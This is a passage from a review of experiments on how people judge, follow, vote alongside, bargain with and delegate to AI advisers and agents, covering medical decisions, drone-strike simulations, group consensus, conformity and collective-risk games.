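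All five gaps are larger than the average of 0.50 that *AI aversion or appreciation?* found in settings where people favoured humans. Fear of bad results can't fully explain them, because participants rated the machine lower even when the child recovered and the machine had made the same choice as the human. Two of the stories described the machine as totally lacking compassion and the human as having plenty. When Bigman and Gray removed those descriptions from the drone story, the gap fell only to 1.03.

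Bigman and Gray argue that people want a moral decision-maker to have a full mind, able both to think and to feel. Participants rated machines as somewhat able to think and almost unable to feel, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the gap. A more direct test, in which the medical machine spoke in an expressive voice and claimed to have emotions, gave weaker support. Participants thought this machine more capable of feeling, but its acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps a machine that claims to have feelings also unsettles people.

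Limiting the machine to advice made it more acceptable. Of 100 people asked who should decide about the child's surgery, 64 chose the doctor with the machine's advice, 32 the doctor alone, and 4 the machine.

A better success rate also made people more willing to accept the machine, but only when they could compare it directly with the doctor. When both had a 75 percent success rate, 7 percent of participants chose the machine. When the machine's rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was still 75, 72 percent chose the machine. The other 28 percent chose the doctor, although that meant 25 bad outcomes in every 100 cases instead of 5. In a further test, each participant rated just one decision-maker, with a success rate of either 75 or 95 percent, and was told that the average doctor achieved 75. The higher rate made no detectable difference to how acceptable participants found the machine or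 the doctor.

The form of the question therefore matters, but it doesn't explain why these results differ so much from those of Chugunova and Luhan. Both projects offered a direct choice between a human and a machine, and participants chose the machine 63 percent of the time in Chugunova and Luhan's project and 7 percent in Bigman and Gray's. This is probably partly because of who the human was. A doctor has training that a machine may lack, while the stranger dividing the tokens had no special claim to know what was fair. The possible harm also differed, from losing a few euros to a child's death. In addition, Bigman and Gray's participants only imagined the decisions, while the players in Hamburg lived with the results. We can't tell from these two projects how much each difference mattered.

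### Patients and their own care

Patients who choose a provider for themselves have more at risk than people who read about a stranger. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that when an AI provided healthcare, consumers were less likely to use it, would pay less for it and were less sensitive to differences in how well providers performed. This reluctance appeared in real and hypothetical choices. NYU Stern's *Professor Andrea Bonezzi's joint research on consumers’ receptivity to medical AI* (2019) reports that it was strong for procedures ranging from skin cancer screening to pacemaker surgery.

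Longoni and colleagues attribute resistance to medical AI mainly to "uniqueness neglect", a concern that an AI will overlook what is particular about the patient. People who saw themselves as more unusual were more resistant. The resistance disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a human provider's decision.

Uniqueness neglect can't be the only objection to medical AI, because Bigman and Gray's participants disapproved of a machine that decided about somebody else's child. But if people worry less about AI when they aren't the patient, hospital managers may accept a larger role for it than patients would. A hospital that surveyed only its managers could then set the AI's weight too high for its patients.

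Researchers have disputed how firm the resistance is. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed the data and found that people preferred the human only when the human and the AI had performed equally well in the past, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had done better. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had claimed only that people resist medical AI when all else is equal, and that patients weigh this resistance against other considerations. On that reading, the two sides largely agree that people prefer a human provider when all else is equal, but that a large enough advantage in performance can outweigh this preference, as it did for most of those who compared success rates of 75 and 95 percent.

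### A robot's advice on drone strikes

These studies asked people whom they would let decide. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) instead observed how far people followed a machine that only advised them. They ran two simulations of drone warfare, one with 135 students in a laboratory at the University of California, Merced, and one with 423 US adults online.

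In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each. A symbol on each photograph showed whether the place held enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. In fact its opinions were random, and it disagreed with participants in half of the rounds.

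| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% of cases | 67.3% of cases |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% of cases | 2.2% of cases |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online result, participants changed their minds in two thirds of cases, though people often describe this as two thirds of participants. The same person could follow the robot in one round and overrule it in the next. The fall in accuracy of about 20 percentage points applies only to rounds in which the robot disagreed. Participants almost never changed their answers in the other rounds, so the loss across the whole task was probably about half as large.

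Participants changed most of the answers the robot disputed, even though its formal weight was zero. They were not simply obeying it, since those who kept their first answer had been more confident in it (66 out of 100 in the laboratory) than those who changed it (49). Participants who thought the robot was intelligent changed their answers more often, and those online rated its ability at the task well above their own. They never learned whether an answer was right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. Moving towards the view of an adviser who seems more capable is sensible, but it misled participants here because the robot was less capable than it seemed.

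Making the robot more humanlike made little difference to how often people changed their answers. Online participants did so in 67.9 percent of disputed cases when the robot had a face and gestures, and in 65.1 percent when it was a plain machine that gave its answer in a text box.

The simulation provides limited evidence about real drone strikes because nobody could die, the participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets. To make it feel serious, they showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a strike. Participants said they took the task seriously, and they were less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. But the experiments included no human adviser, so they can't show that people trust a robot more than they would trust another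 person who sounded equally sure.

Bigman and Gray's participants strongly objected to a machine that ordered a drone strike, while Holbrook's participants usually followed a machine's advice about one. The two results are compatible because most people accept a machine as an adviser.

### Raising the stakes directly

Neither Bigman and Gray nor Holbrook and colleagues included a low-stakes version of the same decision, so their studies can't isolate the effect of the stakes. More recent experiments have kept the task the same and varied what participants could lose.

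Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In three experiments with 2,508 people in total, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, while others had no money at stake. The table shows the results when AI advice was available, first without money at stake and then with it.

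| | Stakes explained once | Reminder before every question | Reminder, and advice shown automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice, out of six | 5.44 → 4.93 | 5.27 → 4.53 | – |
| Correct answers | 10% → 17% | 11% → 16% | 7% → 14% |
| Answered "I don't know" | 1% → 2% | 2% → 8% | 1% → 7% |

People relied on the AI less when mistakes cost them money, but they still asked for its advice on at least three quarters of the questions. They also did worse than people without access to it. In the experiment with reminders, participants with money at stake answered 16 percent of questions correctly if they could consult the AI and 27 percent if they could not.

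Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would make people more willing to say "I don't know", but that AI advice would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments found this weakening. Stakes and AI advice seemed to act separately, and the advice had a much larger effect. With money at stake and reminders, 41 percent of answers were "I don't know" without AI, compared with 8 percent with it. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), in which paying people for accuracy did not stop them from following an AI's mistakes.

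Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found a change in the opposite direction. Fifty-two people diagnosed a made-up bone disease in virtual creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. The disease was mild and the bonus was £1.50 for one group, while the other group had a life-threatening disease to diagnose and a £4.50 bonus. With the AI's help, the second group took longer to decide than the first but was no more accurate, and it more often gave a wrong diagnosis when the AI was wrong. The two groups reported the same trust in the AI.

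This result deserves less weight because the groups had only 24 and 28 members. Both groups also rated the task as equally important, so participants may not have felt the higher stakes. The high-stakes group needed 90 percent accuracy for its full bonus, compared with 75 percent for the low-stakes group, and its members may have relied on the AI because they doubted they could reach that target alone. When participants had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, the typical member of the low-stakes group kept the right answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent in the high-stakes group. Chance could explain that difference, but only barely.

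Even when the stakes were low, people gave up a correct answer in more than half of such cases, about as often as Holbrook's participants changed their answers. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, and some of Johnson's participants might have changed their answers on a second look without any advice. Still, the similar rates suggest that people may follow a machine this often when unsure, whether or not lives appear to be at risk.

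There is weaker evidence that grave stakes lower the share of a decision that people say an AI should have. Bigman and Gray found large gaps that suggest they do, but other comparisons suggest the effect is modest. In the surgery case, 32 percent wanted the doctor to decide without the machine, which is close to the 30 percent of managers in the 2021 studies who wanted no machine in much less serious decisions. In the permit experiment by Horvath and colleagues, a 75 percent human share raised support only slightly more for work visas than for parking permits, although a visa matters far more to most applicants. Johnson's groups did not differ in stated trust, but neither Johnson nor Marcoccia and colleagues asked participants what percentage of the decision the AI should have.

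Higher stakes therefore probably lower the share of weight people say they would give an AI, especially when the alternative is a trained human and the AI would decide alone. The effect on the share they actually give is smaller and less consistent. The larger experiments suggest a modest reduction, but they put no more than 60 cents at risk, and people who could lose a patient or a career might respond differently.

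## Groups in which AI agents are members or hold votes

People can ignore an AI adviser, but AI agents with votes can outvote them. Mo Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how people react when this happens. In their experiment, one person and two AI teammates designed a truss bridge (a bridge held up by a framework of bars), each with an equal vote on every step.

### One person and two AI teammates

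*When AI Overrules You* (Psychology Today, 2025) describes a study in which 175 engineering students each worked through 30 bridge design problems with two AI teammates, called Alex and Taylor. For each problem, the student and both AIs proposed a change to the bridge, then voted on which proposal to adopt by majority. The student then saw whether the change had made the bridge better or worse.

Hu and colleagues varied whether the agents agreed with the student or outvoted the student in each scenario. They also varied the quality of the agents, so that some students had good teammates and others had at least one that was frequently wrong.

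Students whom the agents outvoted did not react with strong negative emotions if the team's choice turned out well. Psychology Today contrasts this with research on all-human teams, where conflict over the task or between members can provoke such reactions. But all the students had AI teammates, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have been more upset if two people had outvoted them. Team size may also have softened their reactions. *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) describes Dutch research in which people in teams of two trusted a human teammate more than an AI one, while people in teams of three found human and AI teammates about equally trustworthy.

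The students' self-confidence did not track whether the team's choice was better or worse than their own. If it had, they would have gained confidence after the agents overruled a better idea and lost it after the agents overruled a worse one. According to an online summary of the Psychology Today article, confidence rose when poor agents outvoted the student. That could be reasonable, since a student who sees the agents' choice fail has grounds to trust their own judgement more, unless their own proposal was no better.

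By contrast, Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* reports that people often blame themselves for an AI's poor performance, which affects their confidence and can lead them to keep relying on bad guidance. People may blame themselves more readily when they chose to follow the AI than when it outvoted them, but neither project tested this.

Even one poor agent significantly reduced the team's performance. To see how this can happen, suppose each vote is on a yes-or-no question and the members make mistakes independently. The student is right 70 percent of the time, a good agent 80 percent and a poor agent 40 percent.

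| Team | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Student and two good agents | 86% |
| Student, one good agent and one poor agent | 71% |
| Student and two poor agents | 50% |

With two good agents, the team does better than any of its members. Replacing one good agent with a poor one makes the team less accurate than the remaining good agent alone. With two poor agents, the student would do much better alone.

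The example also depends on the agents making different mistakes. If both run on the same model and always vote the same way, they win every vote, and the student has no voting power despite holding an equal third of the votes.

An agent's influence can also change during a task. *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence* describes an experiment that varied how much an AI teammate affected a team's shared resources. Human teammates' own performance could stop improving when the AI's influence grew over time, while a decrease in its influence could encourage them to improve. This suggests that staff could learn less if an organisation starts an agent in a small role and enlarges it as people come to trust the agent.

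### Changing how many members are agents

Many groups never vote or assign weights. Colleagues settle on shared terms and habits through repeated conversations, and an agent that takes part can influence them without a formal role. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this process with 127 participants from Chinese universities. In the main comparison, 79 of them played in groups of 24 that included different numbers of AI agents.

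Everyone in a group saw the same abstract figure, made of geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the experimenters paired the players at random, and each player described the figure in one English sentence. Partners then saw each other's sentences and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. There was no correct answer, but higher scores earned the participants more money, so the group had a reason to settle on a common description.

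The table shows how similar the group's descriptions were in the last round, where 1 would mean that they all had the same meaning.

| Agents' share of the group | People | Agents | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 |

The group with three agents agreed more closely than the all-human group, and the agents appeared to adapt to the people. When agents made up a third or half of the group, neither side fully adapted to the other and agreement was weaker. Agreement rose again when agents made up three quarters of the group, but in that case the people had moved towards the agents' way of describing the figure.

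The two groups that agreed most closely described the figure very differently. The shared vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit" in the group with three agents, but "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" in the group with 18. The average score for comparing the figure to something real, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.80 to 0.05. People in the mostly AI group also agreed less with the final description even though they had come to use it, so a manager who saw only the close agreement could easily mistake it for approval.

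Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' influence to two differences between agents and people. The agents' first descriptions were more alike than the people's because the agents shared a model. The agents also changed their wording less from round to round. A person who met a series of agents therefore kept hearing similar descriptions, even though the agents had not coordinated.

### Whether there is a tipping point

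The results suggest several turning points, depending on the measure. People began to move towards the agents more than the agents moved towards them when the agents' share of the group was between 12.5 and 33.3 percent. The agents' influence on ideas overtook their influence on wording between 33.3 and 50 percent. Agreement was weakest at 33.3 percent, but Chen and colleagues tested no share between 12.5 and 33.3 percent, or between 50 and 75 percent.

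The participant numbers also work out to only one group at each level. Members of a group influenced one another for 40 rounds, so 24 members do not provide 24 independent tests of the effect of a given share of agents. A second group with eight agents might have agreed much more closely, and two all-human groups might have differed. The pattern is a good reason to run more groups, but it can't establish a threshold.

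The group with the most AI agents included only six people, so it provides the least evidence about how people react. In the other groups, participants were less willing to adopt a description if they thought it came from an AI. The six were instead more willing to adopt descriptions from partners they took to be AI, by 0.88 points on a five-point scale. Chen and colleagues interpret this reversal as pressure to conform, but a few unusual participants could have produced it.

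The paper states that agents contributed 60.7 percent of the final words when they made up a third of the group, but this figure is adjusted for the numbers of agents and people. A score of 50 percent would mean that an average agent contributed as much as an average person, so 60.7 percent means that each agent contributed about 1.5 times as much as each person. With eight agents and 16 people, the agents accounted for roughly 44 percent of the early uses of the words that lasted, which is more than a third but not a majority.

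The published ratios imply an adjusted score of about 36 percent for ideas rather than words in the same group, so each agent had less influence than each person. The score reached 100 percent when agents made up three quarters of the group.

Chen and colleagues ran three more groups in which a third of the members were agents, changing only how the agents behaved. When they used a smaller, weaker model, similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73. When they told the agents to stick to their own wording, agreement fell by about a tenth, and the ratio of the agents' influence on ideas to their influence on words more than doubled. When they told the agents to imitate their partners, that ratio fell by 43 percent.

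These are also single groups, so chance differences between groups could explain some of the variation. If the differences are real, the agents' share of the membership is a poor guide to their influence. A rule that limited agents to a third of a team's members would allow all four of these arrangements, including the one in which the agents refused to adapt.

### When several agents agree

People often go along with a group even when they doubt it, which psychologists call conformity. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) describes Solomon Asch's classic experiment, in which the other members of a group all gave the same wrong answer to an easy visual question, and participants gave that answer too in 37 percent of trials. The paper also cites research in which people conformed less to robots than to humans on simple visual tasks, but conformed more to robots when the task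 was uncertain.

*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested conformity in 127 people from the UK and the United States. Each participant discussed one factual statement and one question of values in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. Participants reported their opinion and their confidence in it before and after each of four rounds of chat.

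The design had three conditions. In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority condition, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. The third condition began like the minority condition, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth, so the opposition grew from one agent to all three.

On factual statements, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and least when only one did. Their confidence also rose sooner when all three opposed them. When the agents changed sides one by one, confidence rose later but ended higher than when only one agent opposed them, and participants may have treated the growing agreement as new evidence. On questions of values, the changes were smaller and less consistent.

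This measure of opinion change counted movement in either direction, so a larger change does not always mean more conformity. On the measure that tracked direction, the estimate for the majority condition fell just short of statistical significance. Some participants became more convinced of their original view, particularly when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted. Others dismissed the supportive agents as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously, so the number of agents on each side did not determine the result.

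The agents had no votes in this experiment, so a limit on their formal weight would have changed nothing. Their agreement with one another was no evidence for their position, because Lee and Lee had decided in advance that the agents would oppose whichever side the participant took.

In other cases, agreement among agents is informative. Tsuchiya and Baba gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers, or from three AI advisers with a more human manner. The participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person would want to see a speed-dating partner again. They made a prediction, read each adviser's prediction and reasons, and then answered again. Each adviser was right in exactly 70 percent of the cases available for the test.

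If the advisers made independent mistakes, the majority would be right about 78 percent of the time with three advisers and 84 percent with five. A unanimous panel of three would be right 93 percent of the time, but if the panel split two to one, the majority would be right only 70 percent of the time, the same as a single adviser. People therefore have good reason to trust a unanimous panel much more than a divided one, provided that the advisers are independent.

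The actual advisers were not fully independent, because each was a simple statistical model trained on data from the same 500 cases. Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but adding two more did not improve accuracy further. When the advisers largely agreed, participants relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused participants and made them less able to tell when to follow the advice. Participants found advisers with a more human manner more useful in some tasks, but did not conform to them more on average.

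An organisation that buys three agents for a committee may get the same opinion three times. It could better judge what their agreement is worth by asking which models and data they use than by counting them. Lee and Lee suggest that systems should show users whether agents share sources and explain why an agent changed its position.

### When people benefit from avoiding the agents

The players who described the abstract figure earned more by matching their partners, whereas drivers save time by taking the road that most others don't. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), players repeatedly chose between two identical roads. The journey on each road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of players on it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute journey.

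The researchers first tested 50 agents without any people. A daily message told the agents which road had been less crowded the day before, and their average journey took 64 minutes. The researchers then added a warning that many others would see the message and might switch to that road. About 96 percent of the agents ended up on the same road, avoiding the nearly empty one, and the average journey rose to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved about 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families also became more reluctant to take the recommended road, but they did not get stuck on the other one.

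The 24 mixed groups included 240 people in total. Each group had 20 seats, with agents in 5, 10 or 15 of them. As the share of agents grew, the roads became more unevenly used, and people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. All-human groups who received the same warning stayed close to an even split between the roads.

With 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. These averages are close to the 80 and 40 minutes that would result if all the agents took one road and all the people took the other. The average across all 20 participants was 71 minutes, which is worse than an even split but better than the 95 minutes that 20 warned agents took without any people.

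The 15 agents made up three quarters of the group and did worse than the people. They influenced the people's choices, but the people responded by taking the other road instead of following them. If each agent had been travelling for a different person, those 15 people would have borne the delay. The share of agents in a group can therefore affect who benefits, even when people are free to disagree with them.

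### What being seen as AI costs a member

The agents lost out on the roads because of what they did. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested whether the label alone could put a member at a disadvantage. They analysed the choices of 2,234 people in the United States who had played in groups of three. Every player was human, but each saw the other two labelled as either human or AI and did not know their own label.

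In each of ten rounds, the group had two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two players could settle the division by agreeing on it for ten seconds, even if it left the third with nothing. The points lost value as time passed. One round, picked at random, determined each player's bonus.

The rules gave all three players the same power, but in groups that mixed the labels, players labelled AI earned about 73 pence per round and players labelled human about 88 pence, a gap of roughly 18 percent. Of the 12 points, players labelled AI received an average of 3.5 and players labelled human 4.2.

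Players labelled AI were part of the final agreement in 83.5 percent of rounds, compared with 88.2 percent for players labelled human. When included, they earned about 87 pence, compared with £1.00 for players labelled human. These smaller payments accounted for 71 percent of the total gap in earnings, and exclusion accounted for the rest. Even in agreements that all three players accepted, those labelled AI earned about 12 pence less.

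A board could therefore count an agent as present and agreeing in nearly every decision without noticing that the agent was getting worse terms. Godazgar and colleagues point out that this differs from earlier results on gender in the same type of game, where women earned less mainly because other players left them out.

The difference began with the opening offers. Players labelled human who faced one opponent of each kind first offered 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. Players who were themselves labelled AI, without knowing it, offered 3.2 and 2.6. The gap in earnings showed little sign of shrinking over the ten rounds. It was 22 pence when most of the group appeared to be human and 12 pence when most appeared to be AI.

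Players may have expected an AI to accept less, or they may have felt less obliged to treat it fairly. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't clearly show that people gained by dealing with a supposed AI. In two-player agreements, they kept an average of 5.4 points with an AI partner and 5.3 with a human one, a difference that could be due to chance.

Telling players that the AI was acting for a human did not clearly narrow the gap. It was 15 pence when players were told this and 16 pence when the AI appeared to act independently, though the experiment could not rule out a modest difference.

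These results are limited as evidence about real agents. The players were dividing money, and a share of it is not the same as influence over a decision. Real agents might also bargain differently from people. About 9 percent of participants said they had doubted that the supposed AI players were AI. Of the 3,249 people who joined a group, only 2,234 remained in the analysis, and Godazgar and colleagues do not report whether dropping out was related to the labels.

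The penalty may not appear when members can't single out the AI. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), participants contributed to a group in which one teammate was labelled either human or AI, and they learned only what the group did as a whole. Their cooperation depended on the group's behaviour, not on the label. They rated the AI as fair and trustworthy but saw it more as a tool than as a teammate. In the bargaining game, by contrast, players could decide how much to offer each opponent.

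### Knowing which members are agents

These experiments also differ in what participants were told. Tsuchiya and Baba presented their advisers as AI. Godazgar and colleagues labelled every opponent, although the AI labels were false. Chen and colleagues told players that any partner might be a person or an AI, but not which or how many were AI. Lee and Lee do not state outright what they told participants about the agents in the chat.

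Disclosure changes how people respond. In Chen's experiment, people were nearly half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a description from a partner they took to be an AI, even after controlling for how close the description was to their own and the group's. Chen and colleagues regard this reluctance as protective and argue that systems that hide an agent's identity suppress it. But in the bargaining game, labelling a member as an AI lowered what that member received, even though all the players were human.

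Labelling a group's AI agents may therefore lead members to discount good contributions, but hiding them prevents members from deciding how far to trust an agent. Hiding them is the more serious problem for anyone who wants to apply the shares that people state in surveys, because respondents who would give an AI 30 percent of the weight assume that they will know which judgement is the AI's. If they don't know, they can't apply that share or any other.

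## Letting an AI agent act for you in a group

In the mixed groups described so far, the AI agents took part alongside people. An agent can also take a person's place and pay, bargain or vote for them. The person first chooses or instructs the agent, so its actions still reflect some human judgement.

### The collective-risk dilemma

Economists study this kind of delegation with a game called the collective-risk dilemma. Members of a group pay into a common fund, and if the fund misses a target, they may lose whatever they have kept. The game is a simplified model of problems such as climate change, where each member has to give something up to prevent harm that could affect everyone.

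In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) studied groups of six. Each member started with 40 units of experimental money and paid 0, 2 or 4 into a shared fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90 percent chance that everyone lost everything.

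If all six members pay 2 in every round, the fund reaches exactly 120 and each member keeps 20. If nobody pays, each member has a one in ten chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. The group is much better off reaching the target, but each member would prefer the others to pay for it. If one member paid nothing and the other five paid 24 each, the free rider would keep 40 and the others would keep 16 each.

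People who play for themselves can respond to what the others paid in the last round. They may stop paying because someone else is holding back, or wait in the hope that others will make up the difference. Someone who must choose an agent at the start and cannot change it later can do neither, so Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe the agent as a commitment device.

### Agents that people chose or configured

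The researchers compared four arrangements in a Brussels laboratory, mostly with university students.

| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Six agents, each chosen by a person | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Six agents, each configured by a person | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 11 (69%) |

People who chose to use an agent picked one of five, which the researchers identified only by letters. Three of these agents paid a fixed 0, 2 or 4 every round. A "compensator" paid only if the other five members had together paid 10 or less in the previous round, and a "reciprocal" agent paid only if they had paid 10 or more. Five members pay a total of 10 when each pays 2.

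Participants most often chose the compensator or the agent that always paid 2. Compared with what the researchers had predicted from a model of how people play for themselves, fewer people chose the agent that paid nothing, and more chose the reciprocal agent or the one that always paid 4. An earlier version of the paper, Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021), *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, reports that most participants said they wanted the group to succeed more than they wanted personal gain.

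People who configured an agent set its first payment and a threshold for what the others paid. They also set how much the agent would pay when the others were above, at or below that threshold. About 31 percent of the agents always paid 2, and 41 percent paid more when the others paid less. Only 8 percent never paid.

The higher success rates are only weak evidence that delegating helps. Across the two delegation conditions, 20 of 23 groups reached the target, compared with 8 of 12 groups whose members played for themselves. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five even if delegation made no difference. The groups that played for themselves also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to play or delegate.

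Payoffs varied more when agents played. A group can succeed and still divide the cost very unevenly. For example, if one agent pays 0 every round, four pay 2 and one pays 4, the group pays 12 a round and reaches the target exactly. The first agent's owner keeps 40, the owners of the next four keep 20 each, and the last agent's owner keeps nothing.

When the researchers asked people whether they would delegate if they played again, most said they would rather play for themselves. This fits other experiments, in which people pay a premium for control. People who had configured their agent were more willing to delegate again than those who had picked one from the list. But none of them had played both ways, so they could not compare the results from experience.

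In the groups with three people and three agents, the researchers used agents from successful groups, hoping these agents would encourage people to cooperate. The mixed groups succeeded about as often as the all-human groups. People in the groups that failed tended to blame the agents. Twelve of these 15 people thought the humans had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. Most people could not tell which members were agents, so they probably relied on a general expectation that agents are selfish.

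It is also unclear how much any benefit depends on AI. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite earlier work by de Melo and colleagues, in which people behaved more fairly when they programmed an agent. People behaved the same way when they wrote down in advance what they would do in every situation, with no mention of an agent, so planning ahead may explain the effect. Delegating to other people has mixed effects too. In some experiments on giving money away, people chose human delegates who gave very little, which let them avoid blame. In some games where a group fund had to reach a target, delegating to a person helped groups coordinate.

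### Larger contributions without more success

Members of the same research group later ran a bigger experiment, reported in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025). They varied whether people delegated and how many payment options they had, but did not randomise group size or risk. The 460 online participants played in 115 groups of four, with a target of 80. Some could pay 0, 2 or 4 each round, while others could pay any whole number from 0 to 4.

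Participants who delegated chose their agent's first payment and how it would respond to the average payment of the others. They could also set a point, based on how much was in the fund, at which the agent would switch to a second strategy. After ten rounds, every group played a second game that participants had not expected, and delegators could reprogram their agents before it began.

| | Three payment options | Five payment options |
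|---|---|---|
| Size of the fund | Larger with agents | No clear difference |
| Groups that reached the target | No clear difference | About 50% with agents, 91% without |
| How often members paid something | More often with agents | More often with agents |
| Inequality within groups | Greater with agents | Greater with agents |

VUB, the Brussels university where study leader Tom Lenaerts works, summarised the result by saying that agents contributed more but this did not lead to more success. That is accurate for groups with three payment options, but with five, agents did not pay more in total and their groups succeeded much less often.

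A larger average fund does not guarantee that more groups will succeed, because a group gains nothing by going over the target and may lose everything by falling just short. Suppose two groups of agents collect 120 and 64. Their average is 92, but only one succeeds. Two groups of people who each collect exactly 80 average less, but both succeed. In the first game with three options, the agents' funds averaged 91.8 but varied widely, while those of groups without agents clustered much more closely around 80.

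People could be this precise because they adjusted their payments as they went. Many paid more than 2 in the early rounds and less later, once the group was on course. Agents' payments hardly changed from round to round, even though most agents had instructions to respond to the other members and only 16 of 284 had fully fixed instructions. If the fund was heading for 76, an owner who noticed could not add the missing 4.

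Delegators learned between games, paying more if their group had failed and less if it had succeeded. With three options, the average fund fell to 79.9 in the second game, just under the target of 80. Many groups still missed the target because individual funds varied around that average.

Terrucha and colleagues suggest that delegation may help sustain cooperation over time, because groups without agents that failed the first game tended to pay less in the second, while delegators kept trying. But there were only seven such groups without agents, which is very little evidence about how people respond to failure. Delegators also saw how the other members had programmed their agents, and may have been more forgiving because they could see that a low payment was not deliberate.

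Several changes in the design could explain why agents seemed to help in 2022 but not in 2025. The risk of losing everything fell from 90 to 50 percent. At 50 percent, a member of a group that pays nothing keeps 20 on average, the same as they would keep by paying a fair share, so missing the target costs much less. The groups were also smaller, which makes it easier to coordinate without help. The option to pay 1 let selfish members give a little instead of nothing, which may have annoyed the others less. Finally, 91 percent of all-human groups with five options succeeded, so agents had little room to improve on them.

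Groups with agents also did worse than in the earlier experiment. In the first game, 42 of 71 (59 percent) reached the target, compared with 20 of 23 (87 percent) before. A high human success rate can't explain that fall. The lower risk might explain it, if some people decided that the target was not worth reaching. But members of delegating groups paid more the next time, so Terrucha and colleagues think that most of those groups had failed by mistake.

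Theoretical work is more favourable to imperfect agents. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) uses evolutionary theory to argue that committing to the wrong delegate is better than making mistakes directly. That result comes from a model, while the 2025 experiment observed what people programmed. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, including Lenaerts, 2026) still lists the effect of AI delegation on cooperation as an open question.

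### An adviser, a coach or a delegate

Participants in these experiments could not choose whether to delegate. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) let people decide on every turn whether to delegate, and compared delegation with two ways of getting help from the same AI. The 243 participants played a trading game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips whose value differed from player to player, and no one knew what the chips were worth to the others. Players took turns proposing a swap, which the other two accepted or declined.

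Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help from a Google language model. An adviser suggested a move the player could accept, change or ignore. A coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. A delegate made the move for the player, who could not stop it. Other players could not see who was using AI.

The table shows which form of help participants would choose if they played again, how often they used each form when making offers, and how much each form changed the group's gains. Zhu and colleagues measured gains as a percentage of the most the group could have earned. Groups without AI earned 53.7 percent.

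| Form of help | Would choose it | Used it for offers | Change in group gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 55% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | 43% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | 49% | +8.4 points |
| None | 21% | – | – |

The most popular form of help therefore brought the smallest gain, and the one with the largest gain was much less popular. People who chose the adviser often said that they liked keeping control. Similarly, many more people accepted a forecasting model once they could adjust its forecasts. But although more than twice as many participants said they preferred the adviser to the delegate, they used the adviser for only six percentage points more of the offers.

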